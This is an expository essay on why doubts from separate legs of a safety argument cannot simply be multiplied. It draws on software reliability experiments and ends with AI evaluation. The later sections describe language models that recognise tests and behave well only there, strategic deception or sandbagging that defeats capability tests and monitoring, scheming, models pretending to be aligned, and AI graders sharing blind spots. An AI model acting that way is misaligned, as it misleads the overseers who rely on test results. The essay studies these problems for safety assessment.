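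Multiplication can also understate confidence. Starting from 50% confidence, the odds rule gives 99.4%, almost the same as multiplication, but starting from 20% it gives about 99.9%, which is slightly higher. An assessor who was sceptical at first and was persuaded by each leg separately has more evidence than one who believed the claim all along. Double counting inflates confidence when the prior is already favourable, which seems usual for a product from an experienced developer that has reached the safety case stage.

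### When a wrong specification comes with a wrong oracle

The odds rule gives 0.042 and the full model gives 0.062. They differ because the two legs pass the same unsafe systems more often than they would if their results were independent. In the full model, 36% of the 206 unsafe systems pass verification and 23% pass testing. If the results were independent, 17 unsafe systems would pass both, but 31 do.

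Safe systems also pass both legs more often than they would if the legs were independent, 474 instead of 397, because verification and testing are both more likely to pass a perfect system than a merely adequate one. This kind of dependence reduces the doubt. An assessor should therefore worry more about whether two legs agree when the claim is false than about whether they usually agree.

In the table below, confidence in the specification and confidence in the oracle are both fixed at 80%, and only the link between them varies. Verification alone gives a doubt of 0.12 in every row. Littlewood and Wright report the doubts from testing and from both legs in the 50% row. The other figures are calculated, and those in the two columns of model results use their formula.

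| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is wrong | Doubt from testing alone | Doubt from both legs | Product of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no link) | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 0.074 | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| 70% | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.010 |
| 100% | 0.088 | 0.104 | 0.011 |

The doubt from both legs more than triples from the top row to the bottom, while the product of doubts hardly changes. A reviewer who saw only the figures for the separate legs could hardly tell which row applied. Even with no link between the specification and the oracle, the true doubt is about four times the product, so proving that they were unrelated would not justify multiplying the doubts. In this example, double counting the prior causes more of the error than the shared assumptions do.

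The link can matter far more with other parameters. In an earlier illustration, Littlewood and Wright suppose that verification never makes a mistake when the specification is correct. An unsafe system can then pass only if the specification is wrong, which has probability 0.2. If the oracle is correct in all of those cases, the doubt from both legs is 0.00022. If the oracle is instead wrong in all of them, that 0.2 of prior probability moves to another cell of a two-by-two table and the doubt rises to 0.098, more than 400 times as high.

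Part of that change comes from lower confidence in the oracle overall, not just from the link. The upper figure is the same 0.098 that verification alone gives, so 4,602 tests without failure have added nothing. The assessor could have predicted with certainty that the system would pass them. If the specification is correct, a system that passed verification is perfect and will pass the tests. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is wrong too and any system will pass.

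Adding a second leg can lower confidence even when each leg would raise it on its own. In the bottom row of the table, adding verification to testing increases the doubt from 0.088 to 0.104. Every system passes verification if the specification is wrong, but only half pass if it is correct, so a pass raises the probability that the specification is wrong from 20% to 33%. The oracle becomes equally doubtful, which makes the test record less valuable as evidence. Littlewood and Wright searched for extreme cases and found one in which confidence fell from 99.96% with testing alone to 96.7% with both legs, though they thought some of its parameters were unlikely to represent any expert's real beliefs.

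### An example with a larger benefit

Littlewood and Wright also give a more encouraging example, in which the doubt is 0.12 with verification alone, 0.12 with testing alone and 0.045 with both. They describe this as a reduction of almost two thirds and mention it in their abstract as "a reasonably plausible example". In this example, the assessor has more faith in verification, believing that it passes only 4% of imperfect systems when the specification is correct. However, the assessor is only 65% confident in the specification and 50% confident in the oracle.

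The manuscript's description of this example seems to contain a mistake. It gives the covariance between the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle as 0.075, slightly higher than in the first example, but the printed probabilities give −0.075 under the manuscript's own definition. The oracle is correct 71% of the time when the specification is wrong, but only 38% when the specification is right. The published doubts match these probabilities, so the large benefit applies to two legs where each assumption is more likely to hold when the other fails.

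If the covariance is instead +0.075 and everything else stays the same, the doubt with both legs is 0.091, about a quarter less than with verification alone. An assessor would need a good reason to expect the more favourable arrangement. There might be one if a separate team wrote the oracle specifically to catch misunderstandings in the specification, but it is hard to see why the oracle should be less reliable when the specification is right.

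In the favourable arrangement, the legs are negatively related, as Bloomfield and Littlewood hoped a careful designer might achieve. Multiplying the doubts is still too optimistic because of the prior. It gives 0.015, a third of the 0.045 from the model.

### How far to trust the model

All these figures come from an idealised example. Littlewood and Wright chose the parameters themselves and did not ask experts about a real system. They assume that the tests perfectly represent real use. They call this assumption unrealistic, and it was one of the main doubts in Bloomfield and Littlewood's testing leg. They also leave out evidence such as the competence of the developers. They say they are neutral on whether the stranger results would arise when real experts judge real systems, because their results "concern what might happen, rather than what will happen".

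The conservative assumptions greatly increase the calculated doubt. One of them is that an incorrect oracle misses every failure, but a faulty oracle might misjudge one kind of output and still detect a crash. If only this assumption changes, so that an incorrect oracle has a 50% chance of missing each failure, the doubt in the first example falls from 7.4% to about 0.3% with testing alone and from 6.2% to about 0.2% with both legs. It falls this far because, over thousands of tests, even a poor oracle will probably detect a failure in an unsafe system.

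So the model can't determine how much doubt a particular safety case warrants. The gap between the rules is more robust. With the better oracle, the product of doubts is about 0.04%, still only a sixth of the doubt the model gives for both legs.

Littlewood and Wright expected arguments to behave like diverse channels, where adding a second channel never makes the system less reliable, and their results surprised them. They also found no standard way to build the model of a two-legged argument from the models of its separate legs. Someone has to add the variables that connect the legs, such as the specification behind both the proof and the oracle, and then estimate how often the legs' assumptions fail together, because the two confidence figures do not contain that information.

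## Whether different methods of gathering evidence fail independently

It is hard to count how often the legs of real safety cases fail together, because each case concerns one system and an accident may be the only sign that both legs were wrong. The closest measurements come from computer programs. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the late 1970s, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating. All the versions run on every input, and a majority vote decides the output, so one team's mistake does no harm if the other teams get that input right.

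The idea comes from hardware, where duplicate parts usually wear out at different times and engineers can often multiply their failure probabilities. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. The value of a second version therefore depends on whether the same inputs trigger mistakes in both.

### Why separate teams fail on the same cases

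In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. Some cases are harder than others, perhaps because the specification is ambiguous about them, or because a tempting shortcut gives the right answer everywhere else. Call the chance that a newly written version fails on a case the difficulty of that case. Two teams that work separately fail on any one case independently, so the chance that both fail on it is its difficulty squared. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so over all cases

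P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Multiplying the two failure rates gives only the first term and leaves out the variance. The variance is zero if every case is equally difficult and positive otherwise. So when difficulty varies, versions written this way fail together more often, on average, than independent ones would.

Suppose that 1% of cases have a difficulty of 0.5 and the rest have a difficulty of 0.001. Each version fails on about 0.6% of cases, and squaring that rate predicts 36 joint failures per million cases. The true number is 2,501, about 70 times as many, and all but one come from the hard 1%. If one version has failed on a case, the chance that the other fails too rises from 0.6% to 42%, because a case on which one version has failed is probably a hard one.

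Better performance on easy cases makes the estimate less accurate. If the versions never failed on an easy case, joint failures would fall only from 2,501 to 2,500 per million, while the estimate that assumes independence would fall from 36 to 25, which is too low by a factor of 100.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions that come from different methods, A and B, each with its own hard cases. The formula becomes

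P(both fail) = mean difficulty for A × mean difficulty for B + covariance of the two difficulties.

If the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the two methods fail together less often than they would if they were independent. The table below keeps the figures from the example, with 1% of cases hard for each method, and varies only how many hard cases the two methods share.

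| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Joint failures per million cases |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| 1% | 36 |
| 10% | 260 |
| 50% | 1,256 |
| All | 2,501 |

The 1% row represents independence, because B finds 1% of all cases hard and would find the same share of A's hard cases hard if the two methods were unrelated. Even if the methods share only a tenth of their hard cases, they fail together seven times as often as they would if they were independent.

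### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly. Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked alone from the same specification, which left out all information about algorithms so that the programs could differ as much as possible.

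The students tested their own programs, and each program then had to pass 200 more tests. Knight and Leveson used different test inputs for each program because a common set might have filtered out faults that several programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on one million inputs, drawn at random to resemble real use, and counted a failure if any of a program's 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong. The programs were reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 and a worst rate of 0.009, and six never failed.

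The statistical test starts from each program's own failure rate. If the programs fail independently, these rates determine the probability that none of them fails on an input and the probability that exactly one does. Subtracting both from one gives the probability that two or more fail together, and multiplying that by the one million test inputs gives the expected number of joint failures. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent replication, calculates this number as 127. The actual number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations higher, given a standard deviation of about 11. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

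All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. One student with more than ten years of professional experience made faults that correlated with those of a student who had none. Many of the faults behind these failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. So a reviewer who compares two programs and finds no mistake in common hasn't shown that they will fail on different inputs.

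### The dispute and the replications

Avizienis of UCLA and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. They objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed no required development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was small. In their own experiment, six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. They removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair among those faults.

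Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after they first presented their results. They pointed out that counting identical faults does not show how often programs fail on the same input, and said they could find no evidence that the UCLA group had tested for independence. They also argued that the UCLA specification, which ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, left the teams less room to differ. The paper gives only their side of the dispute, and they chose the quotations. But they seem clearly right on the narrow question of independence, because their critics did not report the data needed to answer it.

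A NASA team led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, ran a similar test on 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. Knight and Leveson report that the team also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The team published the study as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They asked for one program from each of 69 combinations of coding tool, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance tests. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 joint failures would be expected in a million inputs, but they observed 429. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. In 121 of the 210 pairs among the other 21, both programs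 failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language or the tool didn't prevent this.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct calculation finds the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, the second circle is larger, and the program gives a wrong answer if the given radius lies between the radii of the two circles. The shortcut works on all other inputs, so programs that used it passed 200 tests. Language models share mistakes on other tasks too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on one dataset and 60% on another.

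Extra versions can still be useful even though they sometimes fail together. The next table compares a single program with a vote among three programs, which fails if at least two of them fail. The last row gives an upper limit, calculated from the average failure rate, on what independence would predict.

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 | 48 |
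| Failures per million inputs, one program | 700 | 6,000 | 387 |
| Failures per million inputs, three programs voting | 40 | 200 | 131 |
| The same if failures were independent, at most | 1.5 | 108 | 0.45 |

Voting helped in all three experiments, by factors of about 17, 30 and 3. Failure rates ranged from about two to nearly 300 times those expected under independence, so no standard correction factor could make the independent estimate realistic.

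Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The evidence is weaker than the averages suggest, because one very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs and produced more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single program would average about 173 failures, not far above the average of 131 for three programs voting. A vote easily overrules one bad program, but it can't help where two of the three have made the same geometrical mistake, and the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs. The study also counted a failure whenever a program disagreed with a reference program that the researchers wrote, which was itself one reading of a specification they found ambiguous in places.

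All these experiments used small programs, and Knight and Leveson said that their result might not extend to other applications. They asked for more experiments, but Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at very high levels of reliability, where designers most want it. For example, if two versions each fail on one demand in 10,000, independence predicts that both fail on one in 100 million. Testers would need about 460 million demands without a joint failure to confirm that rate with 99% confidence. Those tests would measure the pair's reliability directly, so the testers would no longer need the assumption.

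### From programs to arguments

These experiments measured programs, which fail when they give a wrong output and can be tried on a million inputs. An argument leg fails when it supports a false claim about one system, so none of the ratios in the table shows how often testing and static analysis will miss the same problem.

The explanation for the joint failures does apply to methods of gathering evidence. The dangerous faults that a system might contain take the place of inputs, and a fault's difficulty is the chance that a method misses it. Testing often misses a fault that only a rare combination of inputs triggers, but static analysis may find it because the analysis doesn't rely on chosen inputs. Tests on the executable may find compiler faults that static analysis of source code misses. Both methods are likely to miss a hazard that nobody wrote into the requirements. Littlewood and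 Miller's formula then applies, and hazards missing from the requirements increase the covariance.

Knight and Leveson cite one experiment that comes closer to evidence. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of a program in 1988 and found that extensive testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that this is because the people who construct test data tend to make the same mistakes as the programmers. If so, testing is worst at finding the faults that a second program would also have. The misunderstood specification that led to a faulty oracle in Littlewood and Wright's model is the same kind of shared mistake.

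The kind of legs also affects how closely the 1986 result applies. Bloomfield and Littlewood list several arrangements that safety cases have used. In one, two teams of analysts who don't communicate judge exactly the same evidence. This is almost Knight and Leveson's design with analysts in place of programmers, and there is little reason to expect the teams to fail independently. In another, a deliberately simple second leg makes up for the most serious weakness of a complex main leg. Because the developer chose the second method for its difference from the first, the covariance could be much lower, perhaps even negative.

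This works only if the developer knows where the main leg is weak. Bloomfield and Littlewood compare it with designing a protection system whose two channels measure different physical quantities. An engineer who chooses temperature and pressure, rather than temperature and flow rate, relies on knowledge of how the plant behaves in an accident. If nobody knows how the main leg might fail, the developer can only hope that diversity helps in general, which is roughly what the N-version teams did.

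Past faults offer some evidence of whether two particular methods fail independently. Suppose a developer has a list of 100 faults from earlier products, and finds that testing missed 20 and static analysis missed 30. If the misses were independent, we would expect both methods to have missed about six of the same faults. If they both missed 15, their misses overlap heavily, but if they both missed only one, the developer has some grounds for claiming better than independence. The list will make the pair look better than it is, though, because a fault that every method missed may still be undiscovered and so can't appear on it.

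### The doubt that extra legs cannot remove

Some common causes, such as a hazard missing from the requirements, defeat every leg at once. Suppose each leg has a 10% doubt, meaning a 10% chance that its support fails, and two of those ten percentage points come from a flaw that all the legs share. In this example, the claim is false if every leg's support fails. The example leaves out the separate problem of counting the assessor's starting belief twice.

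Write c for the shared doubt, 0.02, and d for the total doubt from one leg, 0.10. If the shared flaw is absent, a leg can still fail for reasons of its own, with probability u. Since

d = c + (1 − c)u,

u is 0.08 ÷ 0.98, or about 8.2%. All n legs fail either because the shared flaw is present, or because it is absent and each leg fails separately, so

doubt from n legs = c + (1 − c)uⁿ.

| Number of legs | Doubt if the legs are independent | Doubt if 2 of the 10 points are shared |
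|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% |

The second leg is well worth adding because it removes almost three quarters of the doubt. The third removes about 0.6 of a percentage point, and the fourth and fifth remove almost nothing, because the doubt cannot fall below the 2% that the legs share. The product of the legs' doubts, however, keeps falling by a factor of ten with each leg, so it understates the doubt by a factor of 2.7 with two legs and 2,000 with five.

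Working on the shared flaw is usually better than adding legs. If the developer checks the requirements and halves the shared doubt from two percentage points to one, while the total doubt in each leg stays at 10%, two legs leave 1.8% doubt. With two points of shared doubt, the remaining doubt could not fall below 2%, however many legs were added.

An assessor who reports 0.1% doubt from three legs must believe that the chance of a flaw that defeats all three is below 0.1%. It takes a lot of evidence to be 99.9% sure that the requirements omit no hazard, that the tests and analyses examined the right version of the software, and that nobody misunderstood how people would use it. The legs can't supply that evidence, because each would look just as good if the flaw were there.

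A less destructive common cause doesn't set a fixed lower limit on the chance of joint failure. In the Eckhardt–Lee example, a version still had an even chance of handling a hard case, so each added version would roughly halve the number of cases on which all of them failed. If the versions failed independently, each added version would cut that number by a factor of 167.

### Kinds of difference between methods

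In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly proposed a way to grade the independence of evidence. Two methods are conceptually independent if they rest on different theories. Static analysis and testing qualify, because only testing runs the program. Two methods are mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, such as testing on a development computer and testing on the product's hardware.

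They generally consider conceptual independence more valuable than mechanistic independence. They rank pairs of evidence with both kinds first, then pairs with only conceptual independence, then pairs with only mechanistic independence. For any safety-critical goal, they want at least two items of evidence that are conceptually independent, and preferably mechanistically independent as well. For less critical goals, they accept a single item.

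The ranking is a sensible guide to choosing methods, but it describes how the methods work, not which faults they miss. Weaver and colleagues recognise this problem. They give the example of two methods that rely on the same incorrect control flow graph, a map of the orders in which a program's instructions can run. The shared error undermines the methods' independence, however different their theories are. Knight and Leveson's programs likewise differed in structure, algorithms, data and length, but still failed on the same inputs.

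They also distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets a goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound, for example that the testers were competent or that they tested the software the developer will deliver. This distinction helps to prevent false legs, because backing evidence can't support the goal without the direct evidence. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the doubt about it by the doubt left by the tests.

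In a later paper, *Combining Software Evidence*, Weaver, Despotou and colleagues treat independence as one of several factors that determine how much assurance each subclaim must provide. They doubt that assurance can easily be expressed as a number, because arguments about systems are large, complex and subjective, so they recommend describing its level in words instead. Their scheme therefore has no rule for converting conceptual independence into a smaller doubt, and an assessor can't cite it to justify multiplying doubts together.

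### Two legs in British nuclear practice

Britain's nuclear regulator looks for two argument legs when safety depends on software. One is production excellence, meaning that the developer specified, built and tested the software to high standards. The other is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the supplier's team examine the finished software. The Sizewell B case followed an early form of this approach, which the regulator's principles then called the "special case" procedure.

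Production excellence should make faults rare, and the independent checks should find those that remain or show that there are few. Bloomfield and Littlewood note that direct evidence from the finished system may cast doubt on claims about the quality of the process. If outside analysts find dozens of serious faults, the production excellence leg is weaker than before, even if the developer corrects every fault.

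Independence here mainly means that the people and organisations are separate. Outside analysts have less reason to defend the software and may not share the habits of the team that wrote it. But if they check it against the supplier's requirements, an omission in those requirements can undermine both legs of the argument. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment were also organisationally independent, yet their programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

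A regulator can sensibly require two legs because neither is good enough alone, without believing that they fail independently. The requirement therefore does not justify multiplying the doubts in the two legs. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe experts judging both legs at Sizewell B, not a formula for combining them. It is less clear whether the regulator has ever accepted a figure that a licensee obtained by multiplication.

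### A channel that may be perfect

In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby described a type of system for which multiplying two probabilities is justified. It has two channels, either of which can shut down a reactor. Channel A is complex and fails on a demand with probability a. Channel B is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning it would never fail, and b is the probability that it is not perfect. The probability that both channels fail on a demand is then at most a × b. If A fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the probability that both fail is at most one in 100,000.

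With two ordinary channels, a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely. But whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so for someone who already knows a and b, A's failure on one demand gives no further information about whether B contains a fault. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied safely even though the channels' failures may be related. The product is an upper limit because it assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does.

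The result requires strong evidence that B has no fault that could make it fail, because b is the chance that B has any such fault. Showing that B fails on fewer than one demand in 100 is not enough. A low value of b is only plausible for a channel simple enough to verify thoroughly. The assessor must also know a and b, and in practice will be unsure of both. If the engineers misunderstood the plant, A may be less reliable than its tests suggest and B may be imperfect for the same reason.

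Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by setting aside a probability c that a shared misunderstanding has ruined both channels, which gives

c + (1 − c)ab.

This has the same form as the floor for argument legs. If c is only one in 10,000, the limit in the example rises from one in 100,000 to about 11 in 100,000. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the shared misunderstanding, so improving either channel would hardly reduce that risk.

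The result is about two channels in a machine, and it doesn't justify multiplying the doubts from two legs about one program. A proof that the program has no faults and a record of its tests concern the same software, so a single test failure refutes the claim that it has none. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate that a system with one failure and 6,635 successful demands could still meet the target of fewer than one failure in 1,000, with 99% confidence, but the case would then rest on the testing alone.

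## Common causes in the evidence about AI systems

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and AI agents, can sometimes recognise from its input that it is being tested and then behave differently, whereas a reactor's protection system responds to a test demand exactly as it would to a real one. AI developers therefore have to look for common causes inside the system itself, as well as in the specifications and test oracles, where they also arise in ordinary software.

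A developer can draw on several kinds of evidence about a model. Capability tests measure whether it can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack. Behavioural alignment tests put it in situations where it could break its instructions and count how often it does. In red-teaming, people or other models search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so staff can read it for signs of a harmful plan. Interpretability researchers study the activity inside the model. The developer can also use records of the model's work inside the company.

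A developer could draw each of these as a separate leg. The table shows which common causes could make each one misleading. The entries are judgements about how the methods work, not measured rates.

| Evidence | The model recognises tests | Elicitation is weak | AI graders share the model's blind spots | Nobody thought of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
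| Behavioural alignment tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly |
| Reading the reasoning | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Interpretability | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Partly |
| Records of internal use | Rarely | Partly | Yes | Partly |

Elicitation means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and extra training. If it is weak, the model looks less capable in testing than it will be in use. The same staff may well write the prompts for both the capability tests and the red-teaming, and if their elicitation is weak, both will understate the danger.

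The table has no row for outside evaluation because outside evaluators use the same methods. Bringing them in means the evidence no longer all depends on the same staff, but they still examine the same model, often in the developer's test environments.

In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic imagined developers who could not rule out that their model was able to deliberately underperform on capability tests or undermine monitoring. One ability, strategic deception, could then defeat two parts of the safety case.

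### Tests that a model recognises

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models that all look alike to an assessor, 50 would cause harm in real use. Fifteen of those 50 detect tests and behave well in all of them. Each set of tests catches 80% of the other 35, independently of the other sets. The 950 harmless models always pass.

| Sets of tests passed | Harmful models that pass | Doubt | Product of doubts |
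|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16.4 | 1.7% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 15.3 | 1.6% | 0.001% |

Most of the gap in the last row comes from counting the assessor's starting belief three times. But even counting it once, while treating the three passes as independent, would give a doubt of 0.45%, less than a third of the correct figure.

More tests of the same kind can't catch the 15 harmful models that recognise them. If the developer instead made one set so realistic that only five of the 50 harmful models recognised it, 14 would still pass it, fewer than would pass all three recognisable sets.

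Recognising a test can also distort results in the other direction. A model might treat an obviously artificial scenario as a puzzle and break a rule that it would keep in real work. Either way, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

The same problem affects claims that training has made a model safer. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, on deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI and Apollo presented the method as cutting the risk of scheming (covert action against the developer's intentions) from over 10% to under 1%. In principle, test results could show a tenfold fall even if the model's behaviour in real use had not changed. This would happen if the model recognised no tests before training and nine in ten afterwards, and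 behaved well in the ones it recognised. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows why a reviewer needs to know how often the model recognised tests before and after training, as well as how often it behaved badly.

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for safety cases that cover the training of its models. Under these guidelines, developers should both track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. An obvious way to measure test recognition is to read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. If the model recognises a test without writing that down, the recorded rate will be too low. The check on the tests would then fail together with the argument leg that relies on reading the reasoning.

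In its guidelines, OpenAI also advises developers to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. This may help keep the reasoning useful as separate evidence, because if those graders penalised suspicious reasoning, training could teach the model to leave it out.

### How often language models make the same mistake

AI models now do much of the grading in these tests, so it matters whether a grader misses the same things as the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

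| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer by chance | 13% | 33% |

The chance rates differ because most Hugging Face questions offered ten options and the Helm questions offered four. Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On Helm, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. On Hugging Face the difference was about 7 points, and a shared architecture added about 8 more.

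Accuracy mattered more on Helm. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their predicted agreement on wrong answers in the regression was about 13 points higher. A developer who picks the best available grader from a rival company may therefore get one that makes many of the same mistakes as the developer's own model.

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between them. Someone writing a safety case could in good faith name the two as independent graders, and a reviewer would find the mistake very hard to spot.

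Multiple-choice exams are not very similar to safety judgements. A third experiment, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, was a little closer. The gaps between the models' ratings and a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65 between models, even those from different companies. That probably overstates how much the models' own mistakes overlap, because an odd human rating shifts every model's measured error in the same direction.

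For a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a response is safe, agreement on wrong answers tells us nothing, since two wrong verdicts always match. What matters then is how often both are wrong at once. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

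Agreement here means both models are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement assumes they err independently. For two models that are each 90% accurate, expected agreement is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A k of 0 means the models agree as often as they would if their errors were independent, and a k of 1 means they err on exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each answer.

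If two graders have the same error rate e, the formula can be rearranged to give

P(both wrong) = e² + k × e(1 − e).

The first term is the product of the doubts, and the second has the same role as the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's model. The values of k below are only examples.

| k | Both wrong, if each is 90% accurate | Both wrong, if each is 99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
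| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

Even a k of 0.1 doubles the joint error for the weaker graders and multiplies it by eleven for the better ones. A developer with two very accurate graders therefore needs much stronger evidence of independence before multiplying their error rates.

Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates they found may not hold for current models, but the trend gives little reason to expect less overlap now.

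### When one model grades another

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a second model, which would answer 90 correctly, grades the answers. This judge has no answer key, so it marks an answer correct if it matches its own. If the first model also got all ten of the judge's missed questions wrong, and the two gave the same wrong answer on six of them, the judge will mark 86 answers correct instead of 80. If the two models never missed the same question, it would mark only 70 correct.

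*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that language models acting as judges on the leaderboards overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company or with their own architecture, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had 39 models write free-text answers to 8,707 questions, and nine judges marked each answer right or wrong. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, scored a small Qwen model at 71% and a large Llama model from Meta at 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge reversed their order. Across all nine judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher scores. This was partly because better models resembled the judges more, but the link remained after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between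 0.35 and 0.65.

In a safety test, a judge that shares the tested model's blind spots would miss the same harms and mark harmful responses as safe. The developer may use that judge for the alignment tests, the red-teaming and the scan of internal records, so one misjudgement could produce three favourable results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends checking each pair of model and judge against known correct answers. For safety tests, people would need to label a sample of responses, including many that the judge marked as safe.

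Older models can also pass their faults on to newer ones. Under OpenAI's September guidelines, the training process should make it easy to identify every later use of a misaligned model, so that staff can undo its effects. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists generating training data and grading as examples of such uses. If one faulty model did both jobs for its successor, the fault could affect both the successor's behaviour and the scores meant to reveal the fault.

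### Several models voting

A majority vote among fifteen graders that were each right 70% of the time would be correct about 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If they had erred independently and each had been right only half the time, all 15 would have been wrong on about three questions in 100,000.

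The comparison with the best model slightly understates the value of voting, because the best model was identified afterwards from the benchmark's answer key. A developer judging safety often has no such key. A vote might still beat a grader picked at random, but fifteen favourable verdicts would justify far less confidence than multiplying together the probabilities that each one is wrong would suggest.

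On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went against it. A developer could make better use of the extra graders by sending a response to a human whenever any grader objects, instead of counting votes. This would produce more false alarms for people to review, but it would use the differences between graders that a majority vote discards.

### Whether alignment techniques fail together

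Developers also use several methods to make models behave well. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that much depends on whether these methods fail together.

They compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the ones they prefer. The second technique is a variant that uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor.

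Dung and Mai judged that five failure modes threaten all three:

- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow training on something like insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely.
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be little easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

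In this analysis, human feedback has only these five failure modes. The other two techniques share all five and are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Adding both to human feedback would therefore not protect against any additional conditions.

A more promising pair was debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds and alters patterns inside a model linked to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai thought debate could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, while representation engineering could deal with most of debate's weaknesses. The two techniques could still both fail if a model's good behaviour doesn't carry over from training. A model that behaves well only in tests is one example of this, so the best combination in the comparison doesn't rule out the common cause that undermines the testing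 evidence.

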